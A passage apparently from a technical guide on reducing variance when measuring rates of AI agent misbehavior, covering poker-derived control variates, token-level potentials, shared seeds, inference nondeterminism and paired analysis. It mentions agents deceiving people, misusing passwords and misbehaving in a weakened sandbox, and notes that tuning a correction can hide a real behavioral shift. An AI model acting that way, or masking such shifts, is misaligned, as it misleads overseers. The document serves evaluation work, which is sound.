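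Giving more labels to the bins where the judge's scores look uncertain is riskier. For one question-answering system, the judge rated every answer in its top bin as almost certainly supported by the cited source, but human labelers found support for only 77 percent of them. The allocation rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five, and the mean squared error rose by 72 percent. An evaluator looking for rare misbehavior could make the same mistake by labeling too few of the episodes that a judge rates as almost certainly safe.

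## Subtracting luck within an episode

An episode contains many chance events, such as a tool call that fails, and the evaluator often knows how likely each outcome was. The advantage sum uses these events as control variates. At each event, the evaluator estimates how much the expected score after the actual outcome differs from the average over all possible outcomes, and subtracts that difference from the episode's score. The control's mean is always zero, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure it.

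The method needs a value estimate, V, which is a guess at the final score from any point in the episode. Let h be the history before a chance event, e the outcome that occurred, and P(e′) the known probability of each possible outcome e′. For a final score Y,

corrected score = Y − Σ [V(h, e) − Σ P(e′) V(h, e′)],

where the outer sum runs over the chance events in the episode and the inner sum over the possible outcomes of each one.

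In one example game, a player gets a good or a bad card with equal probability, decides how much to bet, and then has a one-in-four chance of drawing a winning card.

- **First card.** Let the value estimates be a after a good card and b after a bad one. The correction is (a − b)/2 for a good card and (b − a)/2 for a bad one, which average zero.
- **Second card.** Let the value estimates be c after a winning card and d after a losing one, so their average is c/4 + 3d/4. The correction is 3(c − d)/4 a quarter of the time and −(c − d)/4 the rest of the time, which again averages zero.

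The four numbers can be anything, and c and d can depend on the first card and the bet. The corrected score therefore has the right mean even if the value estimate is poor and the player is unpredictable. But the argument fails if someone picks the numbers after seeing the outcomes.

*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) proves this for any number of events. It also proves that if V is the true expected score, no other unbiased estimate based on the same known probabilities has a lower variance.

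### From the cards to the agent's own choices

Poker researchers developed the method because luck dominates the game and human opponents play slowly. In one two-player version, measuring a player's average winnings to within 5 cents a hand takes more than 50,000 hands.

An early tool, DIVAT, corrects for the luck of the cards in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. It estimates a hand's value at any point as the expected result if both players follow a set of expert betting rules from then on. Zinkevich and colleagues tested it on 70,000 hands that a program played against itself. The standard deviation of a hand's result fell from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets, which by their calculation reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of 5.7.

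Expert rules aren't available for every game. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, introduced MIVAT, which learns the value estimate from past hands. They trained it on up to 450,000 hands and tested it on different hands. In the game DIVAT was built for, it did almost as well as the expert rules. In two games for which no such tool existed, it reduced the number of hands needed by 41 and 33 percent.

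DIVAT and MIVAT correct only for luck in the cards, but a good poker player also has to act unpredictably, so some luck comes from the player's own random choices. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) treats the agent's actions as chance events too, because the evaluator of a program can know the probability it gave to each action. Opponents also can't see the agent's private cards and would have acted the same if it had held others, so AIVAT averages the score of each hand over every pair of cards the agent might have held, weighting each pair by how likely the agent was to bet the same way with it.

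The table gives results for a million hands between two copies of a program.

| What the estimate uses | Hands needed, relative to raw winnings |
|---|---|
| Raw winnings only | 100% |
| Cards dealt (MIVAT) | 67% |
| Cards dealt and other private cards the agent might have held | 38% |
| The same, plus the agent's action probabilities (AIVAT) | 10% |

The saving was larger when the program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, because DeepStack's own value estimates were better. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 85 percent, which corresponds to 44 times fewer hands for the same precision. Their 95 percent intervals, ±220 units without AIVAT and ±40 with it, imply a factor of about 30.

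DeepStack also played 28 matches that each continued until one player had no chips left. Each match was either won or lost, so the score is as coarse as a yes-or-no behavior. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, a win rate of 50 percent, give or take about 20 points. AIVAT, using each player's share of the chips as the value estimate, put the rate at 59 percent, give or take 1.8 points. Counting wins would take roughly 100 times as many matches to be that precise.

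AIVAT also changed the conclusion researchers drew from a match between Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, and groups of five professionals. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After applying AIVAT, *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reported an average win of 48, with a standard error of 25. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided test would have narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. The professionals' action probabilities were unknown, so researchers couldn't use AIVAT to measure how well each of them had played.

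Duplicate deals reduce luck by pairing instead. In duplicate bridge, several partnerships play the same cards in the same seats against the same opponents, and each partnership's score counts only relative to the others. Two poker programs can likewise play every deal twice, swapping seats in between. This needs no value estimate, but the players must not remember the deal when it is repeated, which rules out most people. The advantage sum, by contrast, works on records of games that were played only once. Duplicate deals also remove only part of the luck, as Zinkevich and colleagues point out, because chance affects more than the starting position.

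### Value estimates fitted to the results

The freedom to use any value estimate is also a weakness. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed how badly misleading the results can be. They fitted value estimates to the 10,000 Pluribus hands, then used those estimates to correct the same hands. They corrected only for the cards because they didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities. They gave every situation that came up, or could have come up, its own adjustable value.

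They first adjusted the values to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, with standard errors between 0.025 and 0.113. Poker players consider a win rate of 0.1 immense. The 14 players also can't all win, because one player's gain is another's loss.

Next, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the values to produce whichever result they chose. For each player, they found one value function that made the player look like a clear winner and another that made the player look like a clear loser. Every estimate was at least 19 standard errors from zero, and each fit took only ten rounds of adjustment.

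Their rule is to fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use that broke it. For a behavioral evaluation, it is safest to save a dated copy of the value estimate before the first episode runs. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to show that an update had changed nothing could tune the correction until the shift disappeared.

Kim and Sandholm also looked for a way to reduce variance further when some value estimates are more reliable than others. Each corrected result is a weighted sum of value estimates plus a constant, so if the model that produces the estimates also outputs their uncertainty, the evaluator can calculate the variance of each hand's corrected result. The evaluator then weights each hand in proportion to 1/variance, so hands with uncertain corrections count less in the average.

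They split the hands into ten parts and corrected each part with values learned from the other nine. With equal weights, the standard error was 99. Weighting by uncertainty reduced it to 75, which they equate to needing 43.0 percent fewer hands. But raw winnings had a standard error of 88, so weighting by uncertainty needed only about 27 percent fewer hands than no correction.

The weights can also bias the result. If hands with more certain corrections tend to have better or worse corrected results, the average shifts by Cov(w, corrected result)/E[w], where w is the weight. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at 3 for their main model but at 80 for two others, more than those models' standard error of 74. They had argued that all three would be unbiased under the models' own assumptions. In a behavioral evaluation, a predictor's corrections are likely to be least certain for strange episodes.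 If misbehavior is concentrated in those episodes, weighting by certainty would make the agent look safer than it is.

### Every token is a chance event

A language model samples each token from probabilities it has just computed. The agent in the earlier example asks, reads or searches first, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and then shows the behavior 2, 10 or 30 percent of the time, so its overall rate is 10 percent. If an episode starts with a search, the evaluator subtracts 0.20 from its score, and if it starts with a question, the evaluator adds 0.08. This removes 12 percent of the sampling variance, the same as stratifying the first action, and the evaluator can do it after the episodes have finished.

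Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, apply the correction at every token. They call the value estimate a potential, φ, and define it for every partial text. The change in φ from one token to the next is random, so they replace it with its average over all possible next tokens:

estimate = φ(empty text) + average over samples of Σ E[change in φ at the next token].

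The idea comes from reinforcement learning, but the formula is the advantage sum with every token treated as a chance event. If φ were the true expected score given the text so far, every sample would give the exact answer. Nobody has that φ, because its value for the empty text is the expected score we are trying to estimate.

| What Re and colleagues estimated | Potential | Result, compared with standard sampling |
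|---|---|---|
| How much two models differ, and six related quantities | The quantity computed on the text so far | Variance 1 to 94% lower in all 56 combinations |
| How often GPT-2 writes a given phrase | The probability of finishing the phrase once it could start | Same precision for a median of 1.2% of the computation |
| How often a detector recognizes watermarked text | A formula for the chance of eventual detection | Median variance 36% lower |
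| How often a small model's stories have a given readability score | Learned from sampled stories | Median variance 12% lower |

Of the four tests, the readability test is the closest to a judged behavior, because the score depends on the whole text and the potential has to be learned. Its gain was the smallest, although its baseline was already more efficient than simple sampling. In the first test, the largest gains came from comparing successive versions of one model.

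The phrase results matter for behaviors defined by an exact string, such as a particular unsafe command. For phrases of seven or more tokens, four million ordinary samples contained no examples, while the correction gave an estimate for every phrase from 4,000 samples. The median savings cover only the 3,700 of 7,647 phrases for which the gain could be measured well enough. An agent can usually do the same harm with many different commands, so the rate of one string may be far below the rate of the behavior.

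### When the correction adds noise

A poor value estimate can raise the variance. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) had already used the token-by-token correction to measure how much two models differ, and stated that it never does worse than simple sampling. Re and colleagues give a small counterexample. Model 1 writes "ax" or "bx" with equal probability. Model 2 writes each of these a quarter of the time and "bz" otherwise. The quantity to average is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text.

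| Text from model 1 | First token's part | Second token's part | Total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.24 |

Both texts have the same total, so simple sampling has no variance. The correction replaces the first token's part with its average, 0.14, but leaves the second part unchanged because the first token determines model 1's second token. The two parts then no longer cancel, so the correction adds variance. This happens because the potential counts "b" as a low outcome, even though "b" always leads to a high second part.

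With real models, the correction raised the variance on 1.5 percent of 4,096 prompts. For one pair, two training stages of the model Tülu-3, the figure was 12.3 percent.

To avoid this, the evaluator can subtract only a fraction α of the correction, chosen as for any control variate. Setting α to zero gives the uncorrected score, so the best α can't raise the variance, but the evaluator has to estimate it. Re and colleagues use cross-fitting, which estimates α for each group of samples from the other groups. On the 63 prompts where the full correction had raised the variance, the median variance relative to simple sampling went from 13 percent higher to 3 percent lower. About a third of those prompts still had higher variance than with simple sampling.

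Cross-fitting also lets an evaluator learn the value estimate from the evaluation's own episodes without breaking Kim and Sandholm's rule, because no episode helps choose its own correction. Re and colleagues learned their readability potentials this way. They also chose among several candidates within each training portion, because choosing on the full data could bring the bias back.

### One tool failure in an agent episode

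White and Bowling suggested extending the method to simulators by treating every call to the random number generator as a chance event. An agent's test environment is such a simulator. Suppose a tool call fails with probability 0.25, and the agent shows the behavior in 34 percent of episodes where the call fails and 2 percent of those where it succeeds. Its overall rate is 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 10 percent. With these rates as the value estimate, the correction subtracts 0.24 when the call fails and adds 0.08 when it succeeds.

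| Tool call | Behavior | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Yes | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fails | No | 0 | −0.24 |
| Works | Yes | 1 | 1.08 |
| Works | No | 0 | 0.08 |

Suppose the evaluator expects 50 failures in 200 episodes but gets 60, and 23 of the episodes show the behavior. The raw rate is 11.5 percent. The average correction is (60 × 0.24 − 140 × 0.08)/200, or 1.6 points, so the corrected rate is 9.9 percent.

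The variance of a single score falls from 0.09 to 0.071, a reduction of 21 percent. Even an evaluator who underestimated the effect by more than half, expecting rates of 20 percent after a failure and 8 percent otherwise, would remove 13 percent of the variance. The correction adds noise only if the guessed effect has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true effect.

The failure probability, by contrast, has to be right. If real timeouts raised the failure rate to 30 percent while the evaluator assumed 25, the corrected rate would be 1.6 points too low, and running more episodes would not fix it. This error is nearly as large as the 2-point shift in the running example. Applying the same correction to both arms would cancel it only if the tool failed equally often in both.

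Giving both arms the same fault schedule removes the same luck that subtracting does. If both arms react to the failure as described, either method lowers the variance of the difference by 21 percent, and using both lowers it no further. Subtracting works better when the arms react differently. If failures affect the old model's behavior but not the new one's, sharing the schedule doesn't reduce the variance, but subtracting still removes the old model's luck.

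### What an evaluator needs

For environment events, the log must record each event, its possible outcomes and their probabilities. An evaluator who injects faults knows all of these, even when testing a closed model. Live search results have no known probabilities, so the method can't correct for them.

Correcting for tokens requires the probabilities the sampler used, after temperature and any other adjustment. Services that return only text don't provide them. Even with full access, an episode of 5,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 would require 500 million value estimates, one for each possible next token at each step. Correcting only at important decisions, such as which tool to call, is more practical. If the probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can sample several alternative actions from the model at each of these decisions, without carrying them out, and use the average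 of their estimated values. The correction still averages zero, but it is noisier.

The value estimate has to give the chance of the behavior from each state, including states that didn't occur. It can be a simple table of rates from an earlier evaluation, or a classifier that reads partial transcripts. An estimate built from the old model's logs is valid for the new model, but using it for the old model requires fresh episodes or cross-fitting, because it can't be used to correct the same data it was built from.

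Re and colleagues tested text generation without tools or an environment, and the poker programs weren't language models, so none of these studies measures the saving for a language-model agent. The accuracy of the value estimate will probably limit that saving. DeepStack could estimate the value of a poker hand closely, but predicting halfway through a task whether an agent will deceive someone is much harder.

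## How the induced correlation is lost

Shared draws make a comparison more precise only while they affect both agents in the same way, and they are more likely to stop doing so in a long episode. The estimated shift usually stays unbiased when the correlation is lost, but an evaluator who relied on it will have planned too few episodes.

### Small differences add up over a long text

Suppose a small update changes a model's next-token distribution by a total variation distance of 0.001 at every step. Daliri and colleagues prove a bound which implies that Gumbel-max sampling with shared draws selects the same token in both arms with probability at least 0.999/1.001, or about 0.998. No token-by-token rule can raise this probability above 0.999. The texts stay identical only if both arms select the same token at every step, so these probabilities multiply across steps.

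| Length of text | Chance that it is identical, Gumbel-max | Chance under the best token-by-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | at least 82% | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | at least 13.5% | 37% |
| 5,000 tokens | at least 0.005% | 0.7% |

Rules that couple whole responses can produce identical text more often than rules that couple one token at a time, because they don't have to commit to each token in turn. As an extreme case, suppose every token is a coin toss that comes up heads 50 percent of the time in one model and 50.1 percent in the other. Over 1,000 tosses, the total variation distance between the distributions of complete sequences is about 0.025, so a whole-response coupling could produce identical text about 97.5 percent of the time. But such a coupling must be able to reject a finished response, which is difficult once an agent has acted on it.

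Once two generated texts diverge, they rarely line up again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had one model answer 350 requests twice under different server loads, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, but in most pairs the next difference followed almost immediately. Agents may diverge even sooner. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that independent runs of one agent on the same software task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

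Some correlation can survive in the scores. Let H be the text that both runs share before they split, and let vA(H) and vB(H) be the two agents' chances of showing the behavior from that point. If the draws have unrelated effects after the split, the covariance on a fixed task is

Cov(A, B) = Cov(vA(H), vB(H)).

In the earlier example of an agent that first asks, reads or searches, the first action accounted for 12 percent of the sampling variance, or 44 percent if the behavior occurred only after a search. If two such agents share only their first action, the correlation between their scores is therefore 0.12 or 0.44. In the running example, correlations of this size between the arms' sampling noise would reduce the number of pairs needed from 1,925 to about 1,700 or 1,140.

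Shared seeds are therefore most useful when an early choice largely settles the outcome, such as whether the agent accepts the task. They help little when the outcome depends on a decision 4,000 tokens later, such as whether to use someone else's password. Divergence between the texts doesn't affect the correlation from shared tasks, and the environment's random draws can still match afterward if they are computed from event labels.

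The evaluator can detect this loss of correlation by recording the position of the first differing token in each pair and comparing it with the point where the agent first has an opportunity to misbehave. If most pairs split long before that point, sharing seeds probably reduces the variance little compared with independent sampling.

### Hidden state in the environment

A shared seed also loses much of its effect when one run makes an extra random draw and the two runs' later draws no longer match, as in the call-center simulation. In an agent's environment, this mismatch may be hard to notice because the random number generator can be deep inside a simulated app.

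*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examined this in AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for messages, music and payments. The researchers took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o agent and executed the recorded code again without calling the model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They compared setting the random seed once at the start with resetting the generator to that seed before every step. They tried each method twice per run, making 284 attempts, and counted a run as reproduced only if both attempts matched the original.

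| What had to match the original run | Seed set once | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run was too slow to finish under either method, so its final state is unknown. The gap of 26 runs in the first row mostly reflects differences in printed text. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed with a single seed, the first mismatch involved the expiry time of a login token, a string that proves the user has logged in. When the researchers let those 25 runs continue, 24 ended with the original database changes and verdict. The other four failed runs printed the right text but left different rows in the phone app's database.

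Runs with more randomness matched less often, especially with a single seed. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both methods. Of the 30 runs with more logins, 27 matched with resets but only one matched with a single seed. Runs with many logins also tended to be longer and use several apps, so the study can't isolate the effect of the logins.

The small gap in the lower rows is only partly reassuring, because recorded code doesn't react to a changed login token. A live agent reads the login token as part of its context, so a change to it shifts the agent's output probabilities and may lead it to act differently.

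Two environments can also look identical and still behave differently at the next step. In one run with 65 steps, both methods reproduced the printed output, the database and the verdict, but left the random generator in different states. The researchers then made the same call for a password reset code in both copies. The calls returned the same response but wrote different rows to the music and email databases. The rows differed in both repetitions, but matched when the researchers gave both generators the same seed just before the call.

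Resetting the generator before every step can also change what an agent is able to do, and therefore the behavior rate, because it repeats draws within an episode. In this run, all 20 logins returned the same token with resets, while a single seed gave 20 different ones. The researchers added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one to read data and add a playlist. This worked with a single seed but failed with resets, because logging out had canceled the only token. Resetting at every step is therefore not a valid coupling, since the draws within each arm are no longer ordinary random draws. Computing each draw from a label for the event avoids the problem.

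An evaluator can check an environment the same way, by replaying recorded actions twice with the same seed and comparing the score, the database and the generator's state. The comparison should use a copy saved before the checker runs. In AppWorld, running the checker first sometimes made the software export the wrong database, which would have lowered the two counts in the first row from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. A smaller check of 12 runs from another benchmark, BFCL, found no differences, so not every environment has these problems.

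### The same seed can produce different text

Even with identical prompts, weights and seeds, a model server may return different text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 on a computer, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch and splits long sums among the processor's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives a code example in which the batch size determines how many pieces a sum is split into. When other users send more requests, the additions happen in a different order and the token probabilities change very slightly.

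Such a change matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long text is likely to contain some near-ties. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By the 1,000th token there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore be identical less than 8 percent of the time. For this prompt, rounding separated the texts more often than the 0.001 update in the table above would.

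Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. They send each token through only some parts of the network, and other requests in the batch can affect which parts those are (*DiFR*, 2025).

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, and it can change the agent substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4 percent at zero. Its scores varied by the same amount between runs at both settings.

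Engineers have developed several fixes:

- **A fixed order of addition.** Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after an improvement. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method and reduced the average slowdown to 34 percent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It also accepts a seed for each request and samples with Gumbel noise computed from that seed.
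- **Checking afterward.** Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and rolls back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of requests need no rollback. Only requests that need repeatable text require the check, whereas one such request among 11 cut the speed of SGLang's deterministic mode by 56 percent for all of them.
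- **A fixed batch size.** Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, process each prompt alone and then fill every later batch up to 256 places with dummy entries. Each request keeps its own random generator, so other requests can't use up its draws. In one test, a step that normally took 19 milliseconds took 88 with batch-invariant routines and 33 with this method. It suits large evaluations, which keep most of the 256 places busy, but is slow when only a few requests remain.

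These guarantees apply to one combination of hardware, software and settings, so both arms should run on the same one. Even then, repeatable text may not be worth the slowdown. If generation takes 34 percent longer, the variance of the paired difference must fall at least 25 percent below what ordinary shared seeds achieve. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant routines reduced the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74 percent, and at that extreme the variance would also have to fall by 74 percent. Reductions that large seem unlikely for long episodes, because the update itself would soon make the texts diverge.

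Evaluators have less control over closed models. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting that gave "(mostly) consistent outputs" from two models. OpenAI has since archived that guide and scheduled both models for shutdown in September and October 2026. In *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the same interface, OpenAI warns that support for settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models, and recommends the newer Responses interface. A user on OpenAI's forum reported that Responses doesn't support seeds (*Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*). Microsoft offers a seed setting in Azure as a preview feature, but promises a "best effort" rather than identical results and warns that allowing longer outputs generally makes them less repeatable.

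These seed settings are meant to make one model's output reproducible. There is no documented guarantee that two models with the same seed will receive the same noise, which a paired comparison requires.

A simple test is to send the same prompts and seeds to one model twice, once on a quiet server and once on a busy one, and count how many answers match. LMSYS ran a similar test with 50 trials per setting. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a single prompt, while deterministic mode always produced only one output per prompt.

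### Draws that push the agents in opposite directions

Losing the correlation only removes the saving, but a negative correlation makes the comparison less precise than it would be with independent runs. In the running example, giving the two agents opposite draws raised the number of pairs required from 3,840 with independent runs to about 4,310. Shared draws have the same effect if the update has reversed how the agent responds to the draw U, so that agent A shows the behavior when U is below 0.10 and agent B shows it when U is above 0.88.

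A tool failure could have this effect. The earlier agent shows the behavior in 34 percent of episodes where a call fails and 2 percent of the others. Suppose the updated agent stops and reports any failure, but has become more careless when the tool works and shows the behavior in 16 percent of those episodes. The overall rates are again 10 and 12 percent. Sharing the failures gives a covariance of −0.0096 and raises the number of pairs needed to about 4,200.

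For rare behaviors, the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. At rates of 10 and 12 percent on every task, the worst coupling adds 12 percent to the number of pairs needed, while the best cuts it by 90 percent. But the limit on the loss depends on the rates on individual tasks. If each agent shows the behavior half the time on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, opposite responses could double the sampling variance.

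The paired standard error is correct even when the correlation is negative. An evaluator who used the formula for independent arms in that case would underestimate the uncertainty and report too many false shifts. Other statistics can behave differently from a simple difference, as Sakib's example of a noisier training gradient shows.

### Agents that are too different

Pairing can also lose its value because the two arms have little in common. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 44 image classifiers. The researchers tested each classifier on original images and on altered versions of the same images, then divided the variance of the paired difference in correctness by the sum of the two separate variances. A ratio of 1 means pairing doesn't reduce the number of images needed, and a ratio of one third means it reduces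 that number by two thirds.

The altered images included digital distortions and photographs taken of the originals on a screen or in print. Wei and colleagues classed the photographic conditions as mild if the classifiers' average accuracy was at least 40 percent, severe if it was 20 to 40 percent and extreme if it was less than 20 percent.

| Altered version | Mild | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
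| Digital distortion | 0.32–0.33 | none | none |
| Photograph of a screen | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Photograph of a print | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40 percent with digital distortions, but by less than 10 percent in the extreme conditions. In those conditions the classifiers failed on almost every altered image, so their scores on these images hardly varied and the covariance between the two scores was small. These results compare one classifier under two conditions rather than two agents, but the same limit applies to any pair of yes-or-no scores with very different averages.

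For example, the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox were 39 and 3.1 percent. Even if the newer model misbehaved only in episodes where the older one also did, the ratio could not fall below 0.86. This hardly matters for such a large drop. The ratio may also be close to 1 for two agents that have similar rates but misbehave on different tasks or for different reasons. That is a bigger problem, because a small difference between their rates would still take many episodes to detect.

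Graded scores may keep more of the correlation than binary ones. When Wei and colleagues scored a classifier by the probability it assigned to the right answer instead of by whether it was correct, the ratio for digital distortions fell from about one third to 0.20. An evaluator could keep a judge's 1-to-10 grade instead of reducing it to yes or no, but the comparison would then measure a shift in the average grade rather than in the behavior rate.

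### Estimating the variance ratio in a pilot

The pilot suggested earlier for sampling noise, which compares same-seed pairs with different-seed pairs, can measure what all these failures do together. Suppose the evaluator runs both agents on 100 tasks with four seeds per task. These 800 episodes give 400 same-seed pairs and 1,200 different-seed pairs. The gain from sharing draws is then

ratio = average of (B − A)² for same-seed pairs / average of (B − A)² for different-seed pairs.

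For yes-or-no scores, each average is the fraction of discordant pairs. If 28 of the 400 same-seed pairs are discordant (7 percent) and 120 of the other 1,200 are (10 percent), the ratio is 0.7. Multiplying the 1,925 pairs in the running example by 0.7 gives about 1,350. Dividing the 7 percent by 0.1956, the sum of the two arms' separate variances, gives 0.36. This is the ratio that Wei and colleagues use, and it includes the gain from sharing tasks. Both calculations ignore the squared shift, which is negligible for small shifts.

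With only 28 discordant pairs, the estimate of 0.7 is rough. The evaluator can randomly resample whole tasks to get an interval for the ratio, then plan with the upper end of that interval. A pilot of this size is usually large enough to distinguish a halving of the variance from no reduction, but it is too small to detect a 10 percent reduction.

Running the same agent twice with the same seeds helps find the cause of a poor result. If the seeds control all the randomness, the two runs are identical and the ratio is zero.

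| Ratio, agent against itself | Ratio, old agent against new | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Well below 1 | Sharing works |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The agents respond differently to the same draws |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The seeds don't control the sampler or environment, or rounding separates the texts |
| Near 0 | Above 1 | The draws push the agents in opposite directions |

The pilot should use full-length episodes and the same servers as the main evaluation, because short episodes on a lightly loaded server would hide much of the divergence. If the ratio is close to 1, the evaluator should plan for the number of pairs that shared tasks alone would require. If it is clearly above 1, each arm should get its own seeds.

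## What a correlated design allows you to claim

An interval for the shift is correct only if the analysis matches how the evaluator ran the episodes. The interval will be too wide if the analysis ignores a positive correlation between the two arms, and usually too narrow if it ignores a positive correlation between episodes of the same arm.

### Ignoring the pairing

The simulation textbook chapter *Comparing System Configurations* gives results for two designs that ran ten times each with common random numbers. The first design averaged 2.22 units more than the second. The results had standard deviations of 2.18 and 1.64, but the ten paired differences had a standard deviation of only 0.55. With n pairs, the 95 percent interval is

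average difference ± t × (standard deviation of the differences)/√n,

where t replaces 1.96 to allow for estimating the standard deviation from few pairs. For ten pairs t is 2.26, and the interval runs from 1.83 to 2.61. The formula for independent runs would give 0.41 to 4.03 from the same data, more than four times as wide.

In the running example, 1,925 pairs with a correlation of 0.5 give an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point shift. An evaluator who ran those pairs but used the test for independent arms would detect it only 51 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate would also fall, from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, so the mistake is conservative, but it loses most of the benefit of pairing.

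Pairing has a small disadvantage when there are few pairs, because the paired analysis has only n − 1 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the variance), while two independent arms of n runs each have 2n − 2. The table shows how strong the correlation must be for the paired interval to be narrower.

| Pairs | t, paired | t, independent arms | Correlation needed to break even |
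|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

The loss is negligible with hundreds of tasks, but it matters when each pair is expensive, such as a pair of training runs. Even then, an evaluator can't compute both intervals and report the narrower one, because that would raise the false-alarm rate.

### Counting shared runs as separate evidence

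Suppose an evaluator runs one agent G times on a task under the same fault schedule. Each score has variance σ², and any two scores have a correlation equal to the luck share, λ. The sum of the scores has G variances and G(G − 1) covariances, so the average has variance

[Gσ² + G(G − 1)λσ²]/G² = (σ²/G) × [1 + (G − 1)λ].

With G = 8 and λ = 0.3, the variance is 3.1 times what eight independent episodes would give, so the eight episodes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. A 95 percent interval that treated them as independent would miss the agent's true rate on that task about 27 percent of the time. Adding episodes under the same schedule hardly helps, because the total can never be equivalent to more than 1/λ, or about 3.3, independent episodes.

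Sakib points out that sharing a schedule across episodes makes a comparison more precise but an absolute rate less precise. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by choosing which episodes share a schedule. The table assumes eight episodes per arm on one task, λ = 0.3, and two arms that react to faults in the same way.

| Fault schedules | Variance of one arm's rate | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
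| A separate one for every episode | 0.125σ² | 0.250σ² |
| A new one for each repeat, shared between the arms | 0.125σ² | 0.175σ² |
| A single one for all 16 episodes | 0.388σ² | 0.175σ² |

Using a single schedule throughout triples the variance of each rate without further improving the comparison. If the arms react differently to faults, it also makes the comparison less reliable, because the difference under that schedule may be unusual.

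The same formula gives the design effect for grouped tasks, and it also applies to paraphrases and to episodes that continue from one saved conversation. Sharing one schedule across a whole test is especially risky, because with 400 tasks a correlation of only 0.01 between their scores multiplies the variance of the rate by five. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005) similarly warn in *Statistical Selection of the Best System* that methods for choosing among simulated systems tolerate moderate departures from a normal distribution but perform much worse when one system's runs depend on each other.

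### Summaries that depend on the coupling

An evaluator can safely report any quantity that they could calculate from each arm separately, including both behavior rates and the difference between them, whatever the coupling. Quantities that depend on which episode of A the evaluator matches with which episode of B can change with the coupling.

Counts of changed cases are the most common example. The table shows what an evaluator would see if the old agent had a rate of 10 percent and the new one 12 percent.

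| How the two episodes are related | Only the new agent shows the behavior | Only the old agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Same draw for both | 2% | 0% |
| Opposite draws | 12% | 10% |

The difference between the columns is always 2 points, but the share of cases that changed ranges from 2 to 22 percent. A claim like "the update changed 8 percent of cases" therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes the coupling. The same is true of the number of regressions, which are tasks the old agent handled properly and the new one didn't.

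Even an agent that hasn't changed will flip on some tasks, showing the behavior in one run but not the other. If it shows the behavior 10 percent of the time on every task, two independent runs will disagree on 18 percent of tasks on average. Evaluators can make a flip count interpretable by also running the old agent against itself under the same coupling and reporting both flip counts.

With shared sampling noise, the count of changed actions also depends on the sampler. In the earlier example of an agent that asks, reads or searches, the same update changes from 10 to 65 percent of first actions, depending on the sampling rule. None of these figures is the true share, because the models' probabilities don't determine what one model would have done in the other's place.

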